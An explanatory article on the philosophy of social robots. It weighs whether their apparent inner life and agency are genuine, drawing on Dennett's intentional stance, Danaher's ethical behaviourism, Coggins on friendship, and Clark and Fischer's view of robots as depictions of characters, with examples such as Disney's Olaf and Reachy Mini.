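# The appearance of inner life in social robots: when is apparent agency genuine?

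## Social robots and the inner life they appear to have

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or touch. Engineers have worked on such robots in earnest since the 1990s, and people now meet them in care homes, classrooms and theme parks, or keep one on a desk. Some are humanoid, like Pepper and the smaller NAO, while others look like animals or cartoon characters. People who spend time with them often talk as though the robots notice, want and feel things. This raises the philosophical question of whether a robot that seems to have a mind has one, and what would have to be true of it if it did. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about the answer, partly because they disagree about what a genuine agent is.

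In an invented example, a companion robot about the size of a cat sits on a kitchen counter. When its owner comes home, its camera detects her face, and it lifts its head and chirps. While she cooks and ignores it, it sways, blinks and makes a slow breathing motion. Roboticists call this idle behaviour, meaning what a robot does when it has no task or command. Once a day the robot enters a calibration state, in which it checks or adjusts its sensors and motors instead of interacting. Its eyes go dark, its head turns slowly from one end of its range to the other, and it does not respond if she speaks. In the evening, when the battery runs low, its head sinks and its eyelids half close.

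After a day with a social robot, its owner may say that it was glad to see her, got bored, became lost in thought and is now tired. She is describing an inner life, which is the beliefs, wants and feelings a being has, whether or not it shows them. But she has observed only apparent agency, meaning that the robot seems to her to act from its own goals, beliefs or feelings.

### Agency, belief and feeling

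Her description runs together at least three things that a robot might have or lack.

Minimal agency, the most modest kind, is acting on the surroundings in pursuit of goals and adjusting to the results. Van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind*, use a similar notion, an at least partly independent capacity for goal-directed action, such as walking by oneself from one point to another. Minimal agency does not require experience. Intentional agency also requires that the agent act because of its own beliefs, desires or intentions. Feeling is distinct from both kinds of agency and means being in a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as pain or joy.

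A thermostat has a very thin kind of minimal agency, since it heats a room, measures the result and stops, but we can explain it without beliefs or desires. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat in order to understand it. A chess computer is a harder case. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that in practice one can predict its moves only by treating it as a rational player with beliefs and desires, a strategy called the intentional stance. Even if that is enough for the machine to have beliefs and desires, which many philosophers deny, it would be a large further step to say that it feels bad when it loses.

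Feeling can also occur without much agency. A person lying awake with a dread of nothing in particular feels something but may not be pursuing any goal.

Robots and other objects can also appear to have goals without appearing to have feelings, and vice versa. A robot vacuum cleaner working its way round a chair leg looks purposeful but gives no impression of joy or pain, while a doll with a sad face doesn't look as if it is trying to do anything. The companion robot's droop looks like a feeling, but it may serve no goal of the robot's. Perhaps the designers simply thought a sinking head would be charming. Or perhaps lowering the head saves power, and the software lowers it just far enough to keep the robot running until someone plugs it in. The droop would look the same to the owner but would then involve some minimal agency, though there would still be no reason to think that the robot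 feels tired.

### Why people see minds in motion

People can see a mind in something that has no face or even a body. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a stop-motion film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large cardboard triangle, a small one and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, which were birds in two accounts and people in the rest. Nineteen women told a connected story, typically about two men and a woman.

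A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, so the more interesting result is how closely their answers agreed. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 used words such as aggressive, mean or bullying. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection.

Heider and Simmel traced these readings to particular features of the motion. Viewers see the large triangle hit the small one because it moves quickly up to it and stops on contact, just as the small one starts moving in the same direction. When a third group of 44 viewers watched the film backwards, the order of events was reversed, and the attacker and victim switched roles. Viewers always saw the shapes as pushing or pulling the door, never the reverse, because the shapes move by themselves and the door moves only when a shape is touching it. Viewers inferred motives from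 the surrounding events. A disc crossing a line into a rectangle could be hiding, visiting or looking for something, but it looks like hiding because a fight is going on outside.

They also suggested that this way of seeing makes a stream of movements easier to follow. Once the viewer takes the large triangle to be a bully who wants to catch the disc, one stable fact connects a dozen changes, and the viewer has some idea of what to expect.

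The same applies to a companion robot on a kitchen counter. It moves without anyone pushing it. It raises its head just after its owner walks in, so the movement looks like a greeting. When it lowers its head, the movement would probably look like tiredness at the end of the day and like shame just after a scolding.

The cardboard shapes in Heider and Simmel's film had no goals, yet nearly every viewer saw motives in their movement. Something without a mind can therefore give a widely shared impression of motive. But viewers were responding to movement that people had designed, since Heider and Simmel planned twelve scenes, with a fight, a chase and an escape. Van der Woerdt and Haselager are mistaken when they describe the shapes as moving randomly.

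Robot designers can arrange motion in the same way, and small changes can affect how much agency people see. Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people videos of a NAO robot failing at simple tasks. In one version of a scene, the robot tries to put a toy giraffe in a box and drops it. In the other, it grasps the toy properly and then throws it away. People who saw the robot apparently not bothering rated its agency at 2.80 on average on a five-point scale, against 2.12 for those who saw it apparently unable. The difference is large by the usual statistical standards, but both averages are below the middle of the scale, so viewers on the whole did not see much agency even in the robot that threw the toy.

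### Attribution, belief and reality

What did those viewers think about the robot, though? Thellman and Ziemke argue that research on robots has repeatedly confused questions which need separate answers. The attribution question is what mental states people ascribe to a robot. The belief question is whether people think that robots have minds. The reality question is whether robots do have them. (They add a fourth, whether ascribing mental states helps people to predict what a robot will do.)

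Their example is Donald Duck chasing two chipmunks who have stolen his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger, though they know that a drawing is not angry. So people can attribute mental states to something, in the broad sense of describing or treating it as having them, without believing that it does. The companion robot's owner may say "it's tired" every evening, then laugh and say "of course not" if a friend asks whether she means it. Neither remark establishes whether the robot has mental states.

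The confusions they document are easy to make. One team of brain researchers changed what participants believed about an opponent's nature, but drew a conclusion about whether the participants had adopted the intentional stance. Another moved from whether people see an entity as having a mind to whether it has one. Questionnaires can also be ambiguous. Participants can take "does the robot know where the box is?" as a question about how to describe the robot or about whether it really knows anything. People who have just explained a robot's behaviour in mental terms may deny, when asked directly, that it has a mind.

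This may be part of why the findings on attribution disagree. Thellman and Ziemke report that a 2007 study found people credit robots with memory, planning and thought, but not with fear, pain or pleasure. A 2010 study found a different division, between states that feel good or bad, like pain, and neutral ones, like seeing red. In a third study, participants who could say that a robot either "knew" or "identified" the location of a box tended to avoid the mental word, "knew".

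Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, objects that attribution and belief are not so separate. Saying that a robot is tired is not enough to attribute tiredness to it, since people say things they do not mean, and behaving as if the robot were tired has much the same problem. On Datteri's view, to attribute a state is already to take some view of its reality, and that view need not be a simple yes or no. An owner who attributes tiredness to her robot might be a realist, who thinks it really is tired; a reductionist, for whom "tired" is true because of something non-mental, such as a low battery; a fictionalist, for whom the robot is tired within a story that she is happy to go along with; or an agnostic, who has no opinion. Datteri treats separately the person who decides to talk of mental states purely as a tool for prediction, because accepting a premise for some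 purpose is different from believing it.

The objection works against anyone who infers beliefs directly from questionnaire answers, or who assumes that people who say "it's tired" hold no view about whether the robot really is tired. It weakens the Donald Duck example less than it might seem to, since the viewer can be a fictionalist about Donald. It also doesn't settle whether the robot has an inner life, because even a whole city of realists could be wrong about that.

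### Five ways to make a robot droop

Answering the reality question takes some knowledge of what makes the robot move, and one and the same gesture can have very different causes. The companion robot's head might sink in any of these ways:

1. A fixed animation. An animator made the droop once, and the robot plays the clip back when a schedule or a command calls for it.
2. Wizard of Oz control. A hidden person lowers the head with a joystick, while the owner takes the robot to be acting by itself.
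3. A rule tied to a sensor. The software reads the battery level and lowers the head whenever the level falls below 15 per cent.
4. A learned controller. Engineers train a neural network by trial and error, usually in simulation, and the trained network lowers the head in circumstances that nobody spelled out as a rule.
5. A language model. The model receives the conversation so far and perhaps the battery level, and it selects "droop" from a menu of actions, possibly with a remark about the long day.

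Real robots can combine learned control, scripted animation and human control. Disney's robot version of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, was due to meet guests at Disneyland Paris from 29 March 2026, according to Fast Company's *How Disney brought a robotic Olaf to life*. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Olaf*. Learned controllers handle walking, standing and the neck. The engineers trained them in simulation, with a reward for matching artists' animations and penalties for problems such as noisy footsteps and hot motors, then froze the networks and loaded them onto the robot. Looped animations supply small eye movements and arm adjustments, and short clips of gestures and spoken lines play on top. A human puppeteer triggers the clips and steers the gaze and the walking by remote control. The voice is a set of recordings by the film's actor, according to Theme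 Park Insider's *Let's meet Disney's new Olaf and find out how he works* (2026). For a guest who does not know about the puppeteer, much of the performance is Wizard of Oz control.

One of Olaf's learned behaviours comes close to the invented droop. The head is heavy and the neck motors are small, so they overheat. The engineers tested this by having the robot look upward while slowly turning its head from side to side. With a controller trained without a penalty for heat, a neck motor reached 100°C within 40 seconds and they stopped the test. The controller trained with the penalty receives the motor temperatures as an input. It used less force well before the motor got hot, and as the temperature neared 80°C it lowered the head towards level, which takes more effort at first but less afterwards. In an hour-long run the motor settled at about 77°C. A passer-by could easily think the snowman's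 neck was tired. The feedback between temperature and posture is real, and together with the way the legs correct the robot's balance against the ground, it makes a fair case for minimal agency. But the goal came from a reward that the engineers wrote, and the behaviour can be explained without supposing that Olaf has a belief about heat, let alone feels discomfort.

The conversation app for Reachy Mini, a small desk robot, is a well-documented case of a language model choosing a robot's speech and actions. Geerling tried out the robot in February 2026 in *Testing Reachy Mini*, and Schaeff describes the design in *Build a Talking Robot with Gemini Live and Reachy Mini*. The model processes the user's speech, answers aloud, and can call functions that make the robot dance, move its head, take a picture or play a recorded clip of an emotion such as sadness. It can also choose not to act by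 calling a function named "do_nothing". Separate software starts the robot's breathing motion whenever no other movement is under way, "so it always looks alive". If nobody speaks for about 15 seconds, the app sends the model a message inviting it to dance, show an emotion, look around or do nothing. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, describes language models as letting robots start actions based on context they have inferred. When Reachy Mini acts after a silence, the model picks the action, but a timer triggers the choice, and any emotion the robot shows is a recorded movement.

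Letting a language model control a robot's body seems to make the robot appear more alive. Datta, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ARIS*, built a system for Pepper in which a language model decides which speech, vision and movement functions to call, including high-fives and dances. Their 23 participants rated it as more animate (by 0.70 standard deviations) and more humanlike (by 1.05) than a version that only talked. The full system also recognised faces and kept a record of who was related to whom, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gestures.

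Some developers train robots directly to give the impression of inner life. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ChatGPT composes Pepper's gestures during the conversation, and the researchers tune them using people's evaluations. Other developers still use stored gestures for some movements. The humanoid in *SocialHumanoid* (2026) generates most of its gestures with a trained model but takes its wave and its bow from a library of 100 stored clips, because the training data contained few examples of such gestures. The same control software carries out both kinds, and a spectator sees one continuous performance.

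Publicity for social robots seldom details what controls their behavior. *Disney unveils AI-powered robots that can interact with guests autonomously* (blooloop, 2026) describes three robotic Anzellans, tiny aliens from *Star Wars*, that Disney presented in November 2026. If "autonomously" is accurate, no puppeteer is choosing each gesture, but the gestures could still come from a stored clip, a sensor rule, a trained network or a language model.

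## The view that reliable behaviour is enough

If a stored clip and a trained network can produce the same droop, perhaps the difference between them doesn't matter. On this view, a robot that behaves reliably enough like something with beliefs and desires has them, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes the best-known case for this view. The case concerns belief and desire, and therefore intentional agency, but leaves open whether a robot feels anything.

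### Dennett's test for a believer

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designers meant it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated to work from, and it has a definite procedure:

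1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

Dennett's rule of thumb for the second step is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Attributing a false belief to it requires a special explanation, such as a lie it was told. For desires, the predictor starts with a short basic list (for people, things like survival, food and comfort) and adds whatever the agent thinks will help it get them. The predictor also starts by assuming perfect rationality, and assumes less when the behaviour requires it.

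Predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires is so familiar that it's easy to miss how much it achieves. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the phone, learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate the car's path through every junction on the way.

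Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense, with no further test to pass.

The intentional stance has to supply predictions that we didn't have before. Otherwise, it would be far too easy to attribute beliefs to things. Dennett admits that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent who believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and someone has made up the beliefs to fit.

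Another worry is that this view makes belief depend on the observer. Dennett replies that people are free to take the stance or not, but their choice doesn't determine whether its predictions come true. His Martians could calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors and still miss the fact that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

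### Beliefs as real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern like that is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots alternating with ten white ones along each row, so that the eye sees five black squares. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, and sending the rule takes far fewer. If a faulty printer has spoiled some dots, the sender can add a list of exceptions. Naming one position out of 900 takes about ten bits, so nine spoiled dots add about 90 bits, and the rule with its exceptions is still much shorter than the full list. With 90 spoiled dots, a list of this kind is about as long as the full list, though cleverer codes still save something. With enough noise, no description is shorter than listing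 the dots, and there is no pattern left.

On this account, beliefs and desires are part of a compressed description of behaviour. It is easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at him, but hopeless to do it by tracing light from the brick to his eye and signals from there to his muscles. The compressed description has exceptions, because people forget things and reason badly. Dennett argues that people who bet on a real pattern, at odds that allow for these exceptions, get rich. Astrologers see patterns too, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

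The idea has spread well beyond the philosophy of mind. *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (University of Arizona, 2026), an interview with one of the editors of a new volume on Dennett's essay, describes chapters on physics, biological species, economic welfare and whether large neural networks can understand anything.

A short run of behaviour doesn't meet this standard, because it fits too many descriptions. Dennett borrows John McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, in which a short stretch of cipher may have several unrelated solutions but a long one is much less likely to. A long record of only one kind of behaviour isn't enough either. A robot that has greeted its owner every evening for a year is reliable, but being "voluminously" predictable requires successful predictions about many kinds of behaviour.

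Dennett treats beliefs as patterns and accepts the drawback that there may be no deeper fact about which of two interpretations describes a person's real beliefs. Two people might interpret the same woman differently, predict her behaviour equally well for years, and still disagree about something as grave as whether she will kill herself. Even if one of them turns out to be right about that, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about whose interpretation was  correct. Similarly, if one member of a household finds the robot curious and another finds it wary, and both predict it well, there may be no fact about which it is.

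### Applying the test to the companion robot

Suppose a simple rule makes the companion robot droop when its battery is low. For a month, its owner and an engineer predict when it will droop. The owner treats it as a creature that gets tired, so she expects it to flag after a busy day, save its strength before a party and perk up if something exciting happens. The engineer uses only the battery level. Their predictions agree on most evenings because a busy day drains the battery, which is why the owner's reading seemed good. But when they disagree, the engineer is right. The owner's reading of the robot's greeting as genuine also fails if the robot chirps just as warmly at a photograph of her.

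So the engineer's description is shorter and has fewer exceptions. The same reasoning doesn't let Martian physics show that people have no beliefs, because the Martian calculation is vastly longer than ours and leaves out a pattern. The engineer's rule for the droop takes one line and leaves out no pattern.

Dennett doesn't quite require that talk of beliefs and desires bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks he should, and proposes a "unity condition" under which such talk is legitimate only when it does this. Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. It would add something if the animal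 moved in many different ways in many different surroundings, and all the movements had in common was that each was a way to get food in the surroundings where it occurred.

A more capable robot, with wheels and a charging dock, could satisfy Bennett's criterion. It drives straight to the dock when the way is clear, goes round the table when a shopping bag is in the way, and finds its owner and chirps until she follows it when someone has unplugged the dock. These movements have little in common except that each tends to get the battery charged, and the short way to describe them is that the robot wants to charge and thinks each movement will work. Mistakes can also support this description. If the robot backs up against a white shoebox, the natural explanation is that it took the box for the dock. Bennett allows for such errors by asking whether the surroundings resemble ones where the movement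 would have succeeded.

On Dennett's view, this robot would have a decent claim to intentional agency, whether engineers had trained it or programmed it by hand. If they had written one rule for each of the three days, though, a new obstacle on Thursday would probably reveal that. Its behaviour so far gives no reason to think that a low battery feels unpleasant to it.

A robot run by a language model is harder to judge. Assuming that it understands a sad remark and wants to be kind helps predict its reply, and nobody has a short engineering rule that predicts it better. But some of its behaviour may have a simpler explanation. Reachy Mini, for instance, has a timer that makes it stir after a period of silence, so timing the silence predicts the movement better than assuming the robot is bored.

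Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, holds that an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward takes this to be essentially the same as adapting robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward worried that language models may change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as an irrelevant feature of the prompt. A companion robot that comforts its owner when she says "I'm sad" but tells her a joke when she says "I am sad" would do badly by this standard. Models differ in this respect and have changed since Ward wrote, so each robot would need its own test.

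### Danaher's argument about moral status

The ethicist John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, also relies on behaviour, but the question is when people should grant a robot moral status. To have moral status is to be something that others may not treat just as they please. Danaher calls the position ethical behaviourism, and the argument has two premises:

1. If a robot is roughly equivalent in its performance to another being that, as people widely agree, has significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot the same status.
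2. Robots can be roughly equivalent in their performance to such beings.

It follows that it can be right to give robots significant moral status. Equivalent performance means consistently behaving like a being that has that status. If dogs have moral status because they can feel pain, then a robot that consistently behaves as if it were in pain should have the same status as a dog, and it might be wrong to damage it or switch it off without good reason. The equivalence need only be rough, because no two people behave exactly alike. Danaher says it would be odd to deny a robot moral status because it doesn't fidget or sweat.

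Danaher's argument depends mostly on its first premise, which he defends by pointing to the limits of what we can know. He accepts that feeling ultimately gives a being its moral status, but nobody can observe anyone else's feelings. Even neuroscientists who link a pattern of brain activity to pleasure have to ask the person in the scanner what they felt. So if feeling is to guide how we treat others, we have to detect it through behaviour.

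Danaher applies this view even to philosophical zombies, imagined beings that look and act just like humans but have no experience. He would treat a zombie like any other human, because nothing could reveal that it lacked experience. He also thinks it doesn't matter what a being is made of. If someone learned that their spouse of twenty years was a silicon-based alien, he thinks it would be cruel to start treating the spouse as a thing.

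People who don't want to owe anything to a yelping robot can avoid this only by deciding that yelping was never a good enough ground for duties to dogs. Danaher thinks this only postpones the problem, because whatever replaces yelping will be another observable pattern that a robot might show. He uses "behaviour" very broadly here, to include the workings of the brain. This makes the premise easier to accept, but it also concedes a good deal, because someone who says that a robot must have something like an animal's pain system before its yelps count can now call that demand about mechanism a demand about behaviour. Danaher doubts that such a demand is justified.

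How hard it is to satisfy the second premise depends on what the robot is compared with. Matching a competent adult human would be very hard, but matching a chicken or a mouse might not be, and many people think we owe something to those animals. Danaher leans towards the lower standard because it seems worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that doesn't. Some robots may already be close to that standard, though he adds that even the most sophisticated might fail a careful comparison.

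None of this shows that a robot feels. Danaher says explicitly that the thesis concerns what we have grounds to believe and do, not what consciousness is. We could have good grounds for treating a robot as though it were in pain even if it were not. To conclude that it is in pain, we also need the premise that pain best explains its behaviour. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critical reply, argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on this kind of inference to the best explanation. That seems right, and it makes more evidence relevant than Danaher would like. A dog's yelp has no obvious explanation other than pain, because dogs have nerves much like ours, whereas a robot's yelp may come from a bump sensor and a sound file. Behaviour designed to impress is also weaker evidence in any case.

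Attributing agency instead requires additional evidence that the robot pursues goals and adjusts when something gets in its way. A robot that only whimpered and recoiled might come close to some animal's pain behaviour while showing very little agency. There is a good case that the wheeled robot that gets to its dock by any available route has agency, though it shows no pain behaviour.

### A thermostat, a remote-controlled robot and a good ten minutes

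Dennett thinks a thermostat only just qualifies as having beliefs. He is prepared to grant it about half a dozen, and he sees "no magic moment" in the progression from thermostats, through robots that help around the house, to people. They differ in how closely their internal states fit one particular world. A thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. If the device also had an eye that could spot shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel, it would be very hard to imagine it running anything but a heating system. Bennett agrees that this is a matter of degree, but thinks that some things, including thermostats, fall below the bottom of the scale. Danaher's argument gives no reason to grant a thermostat moral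 status, because a thermostat doesn't behave like any being that has it.

The remote-controlled robot is a harder case for this view. Suppose that a hidden operator runs the companion robot for months, and that the owner predicts its behaviour very well by asking what it believes and wants. Dennett's procedure is to work out those beliefs from what the thing has been exposed to. This gives the wrong answers for the robot, because the beliefs that predict its behaviour are the operator's. For example, it greets by name a visitor whom its camera has never seen, because the operator went to school with her, and it goes limp at one o'clock, when the operator has lunch.

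That is the right verdict, but the owner reaches it only because the operator slips up. If the operator never made a mistake or took a break, she would have to find out where the decisions were being made, which is a question about causes. Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous stored table, is a stronger case of the same problem. On Danaher's view, an owner who knew nothing of the operator might have good grounds to treat the robot like a person, and would lose them when she discovered the operator. That is consistent, since grounds change with the evidence, but the robot itself would have been the same throughout.

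A robot may be convincing for only ten minutes. It remembers a visitor's name, asks about her journey and laughs in the right place, but in the eleventh minute it asks about her journey again. Predictions that treat it as an interested listener now start to fail, so the robot fails Dennett's test. It also fails Danaher's requirement of consistency. He imagines a friend who limps into the office complaining of a sore leg, but who is running up and down the street the next day and never mentioned the leg to anyone else. The friend's other behaviour exposes the pretence, and a robot should face the same kind of checking. Danaher doesn't say how long the checking should last, but its variety probably matters more than its length, since an hour of small talk may reveal less than one unexpected question.

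### Friendship and other minds

Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, argues against a similar view of friendship, which Coggins assembles from several writers, including Danaher, and calls the performance account. It starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of everyday dealings to acting on a stage. Waiters smile at customers they dread, and friends also perform when they laugh at a weak joke or pretend to listen. On this account, we call people friends even though we can't see what is behind their performance, so a robot that kept up the same performance should count as a friend too.

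Coggins answers that people become friends by dropping the performance. The main example is a gay man who passes as straight at work because he has faced discrimination before. He comes to trust one colleague and tells that colleague the truth. This means dropping his act, and the risk he takes is part of what makes it an invitation to friendship. The secret could be much smaller, such as an unfashionable hobby, but it has to be true and not something he tells everybody. Coggins argues that robots have no experiences and therefore no biography, so whatever a robot confides is fiction, however well it performs.

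A behaviourist can reply that the colleague, too, has only behaviour to go on, since a liar could have made the same confession in the same words. If the colleague believes the man, it is because the confession fits what he says and does afterwards, and what a robot confides could be checked in the same way.

This is a fair point about evidence, but Coggins's condition is that the disclosure must be true, and a false one doesn't satisfy it even if nobody finds out. The objection's weak spot is that Coggins takes it as settled that robots experience nothing, which a behaviourist would want to see argued. Robots also have histories of a sort, and the companion robot could truthfully report that it fell off the counter in March. For Coggins that wouldn't be enough, because the disclosure has to convey something of what it is like to be the one who makes it. So the objection depends on whether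 robots feel anything. A robot with beliefs and goals but no feeling would fail as a friend by this standard, but it could still be an agent.

The behaviourist also overstates the similarity between judging robots and judging other people. Each of us knows only our own mind from the inside. Other people resemble us in body, ancestry and upbringing as well as behaviour, whereas a robot resembles us only in behaviour. This doesn't prove that the robot feels nothing, but it lets us doubt that it has feelings without doubting that other people do. Danaher would reply with the example of a spouse from Andromeda, whose body and ancestry also differ from ours. It's a good example, but much of its force comes from the twenty years of marriage, and no robot has a comparable record.

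Coggins also makes a point that should bother behaviourists because it concerns observable behaviour. The colleague in the office story keeps the secret, but robots almost always send the manufacturer what their users tell them. People don't usually put up with that from a friend.

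## The view that a social robot portrays an agent

The comparison between everyday life and the stage leaves out the difference between performer and character. An actor who plays a murderer hasn't killed anyone. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) apply this distinction to robots. They propose that people take a social robot to be a depiction of an agent, meaning a physical thing that represents a character, as a puppet does. On this view, an owner who says her robot is glad to see her is describing a character, and she can be right about the character while knowing that the machine itself isn't glad.

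Clark and Fischer offer this view to explain why people talk to robots, show them things and play games with them even though they know that robots are metal and plastic. This looks irrational, but people also chat with Kermit the Frog, and nobody thinks they have mistaken the puppet for a living frog.

The proposal is a psychological claim about what people take robots to be. Whether a robot has a mind is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse, and Clark and Fischer sometimes confuse them.

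### The machine, the depiction and the character

On this account, every depiction has three levels. The first level of Michelangelo's *David* is the raw object, a piece of Carrara marble more than five metres tall. The second is the marble taken as a depiction, which includes some of its features, such as its shape, but leaves out others, such as surface damage and pigeon droppings. The third is the character David, who is about to attack Goliath and whom viewers have to imagine. Someone can point at the statue and truthfully say "that's marble", "that's a Michelangelo" or "that's David".

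The parts correspond across the levels. One lump of marble is also a sculpted hand, which stands for David's hand. People use the same word at each level, so a remark about David's hand may be about the sculpture or the man.

A statue prompts viewers to imagine its character in another place and time, whereas a puppet or a social robot presents its character as being here and now. When someone kicks a ball to Asimo, Honda's humanoid, and it kicks the ball back, the character is where the machine is and moves when the machine moves. The ball really moves too, and Clark and Fischer point out that a character can do real things in this way, and that a skilful enough Asimo could play in a real football match.

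For the companion robot on the kitchen counter, the levels come apart like this:

| What the owner attends to | When the robot greets her | When its neck jams |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | A camera detects a face, motors lift the head and a speaker plays a sound | A gear has stripped and a motor is straining |
| The machine taken as a depiction | A lifted head and a chirp, which together look and sound like a greeting | A head stuck halfway, which the designers never meant to represent anything |
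| The character | A small creature that is pleased she is home | A creature with a stiff neck, or for the moment no creature at all |

A person greeting a social robot attends mostly to the character it portrays and passes over whatever doesn't fit. Clark and Fischer describe a Danish woman, whom they call Beth, meeting a robot named Smooth that was handing out water. When Smooth said "Cheers!", Beth lifted her glass, said "Cheers" and laughed, although Smooth has no arms and could not have drunk with her. She took its speech as part of the character and ignored the missing arms. She also briefly treated Smooth as a piece of equipment when she broke off to talk to a friend in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a person who had been speaking English to her.

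A breakdown forces the same switch. In *On depicting social agents*, a reply to their critics, Clark and Fischer (2023) agree that people stay absorbed in a character as long as things go smoothly, and that an inconsistency breaks their absorption and draws their attention to the machine. The same happens in a theatre when an actor forgets a line or the scenery falls over. If a robot stops moving, the person has to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died, and may decide differently a minute later.

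The companion robot's evening droop is a clever way around this problem. A low battery would normally draw the owner's attention to the machine, but the designers present it as the character's tiredness, so she can keep attending to the character as the battery runs down.

People differ in whether they respond socially to a robot. When Sony's robot dog Aibo greeted participants in one of Fischer's experiments and asked how they were, some answered politely and asked it the same question. One man paused for two seconds and said "Go straight", the first instruction he had to give it. About half of the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist at a university began with a greeting, and they were also more polite and more inclined to small talk than the others. The proportion of people who return a robot's greeting has ranged from 97 per cent, among children and teenagers meeting a humanoid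 in a laboratory, to 40 per cent for a robotic wheelchair. Clark and Fischer cite this variation against an older theory, the media equation, which holds that people automatically respond to machines socially, whatever they know about them. The variation does count against that theory, but it is weaker evidence for the view that robots depict agents, because someone who sincerely believed that the robot was an agent would also return its greeting.

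### Feeling for a character one does not believe in

If people know that the character isn't real, their feelings about it need explaining. Clark and Fischer begin their explanation with films. In a 1994 experiment, 150 undergraduate women watched a five-minute clip from *Steel Magnolias* in which a mother, at a cemetery, talks about her daughter's death. About a fifth of them cried, and the others showed bodily changes typical of sadness. Their sadness was real, but it was about M'Lynn, the fictional mother, and not about Sally Field, the actress who played her.

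People respond to robots in a similar way. Adults who watched a video of a man punching and choking Pleo, a small robot dinosaur, were more aroused than those who watched him stroke it, and they reported more pity for Pleo and more anger at the man. On an online forum, owners of Aibo wrote that it got angry or sad and that they considered it one of the family. Three-quarters of their posts also contained words like "battery", "toy" or "computer". The owners evidently had both the machine and the character in mind at once, much as a film fan can weep over a scene and admire the acting.

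Puppeteers have relied on this for centuries, and Lewis, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Strings*, tried to write down what they know in a form robot designers can use. The team drew 13 principles from puppetry books with a puppeteer's help, and three professional puppeteers then helped cut them to eight. The most basic is that a living puppet is always breathing. A slight, regular movement is usually enough, and quick, shaky breaths make the puppet look anxious. A puppet should look at a box before picking it up, or it will seem distracted. It should nearly always be moving a little, so that the audience pays attention when it goes still. The puppet should also react if something bangs at the back of the hall.

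Another principle is that the audience fills the gaps. Audiences find emotion in everything a puppet does, including its stillness, and they ignore what they don't need. One puppeteer told Lewis and colleagues that spectators notice the person holding the puppet for about 30 seconds, after which the puppeteer "completely disappears", though still in full view. This is craft knowledge, and the study did not measure audiences' responses. But it fits the depiction view, since it suggests that people can see who is moving a figure and still care what happens to it. The companion robot's breathing motion, and the way it turns to its owner's face before it chirps, are puppeteers' techniques, though no puppeteer operates the robot.

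Some philosophers give a similar account of chatbots, which have no body to animate. A bereaved person may know that a friend is dead and still find comfort in replies from a chatbot that imitates the friend's way of talking. On this account, people can pretend simply by answering the chatbot's questions, laughing at its jokes and taking its advice, without any conscious thought of pretending. The resulting feelings can be strong. When the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, switched off its erotic features, users described grief and heartbreak at what they saw as a change in someone they loved.

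The same philosophers suggest that people care more about an artificial persona the more they imagine it carrying on with its life between conversations, as viewers of a sitcom wonder what the characters have been doing since last week. The distress over Replika is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because the users had also lost a real daily activity. If they are right, a robot has an advantage over a chatbot, because it is still on the counter when nobody is talking to it, and an owner at work can easily picture it waiting for her.

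Feelings about fictions usually don't lead people to do much. Nobody in the audience calls an ambulance when Hamlet stabs Polonius. Clark and Fischer expect the same with robots. If a forklift truck injured a man, they say, a bystander would rush to help him, but if it hit the robot Asimo, she would eventually tell the owner. Some commentators objected that this case is invented and that real ones look different. Soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with, and have held a funeral for a broken mine-disposal robot. People also hesitate to switch off a robot that begs them not to.

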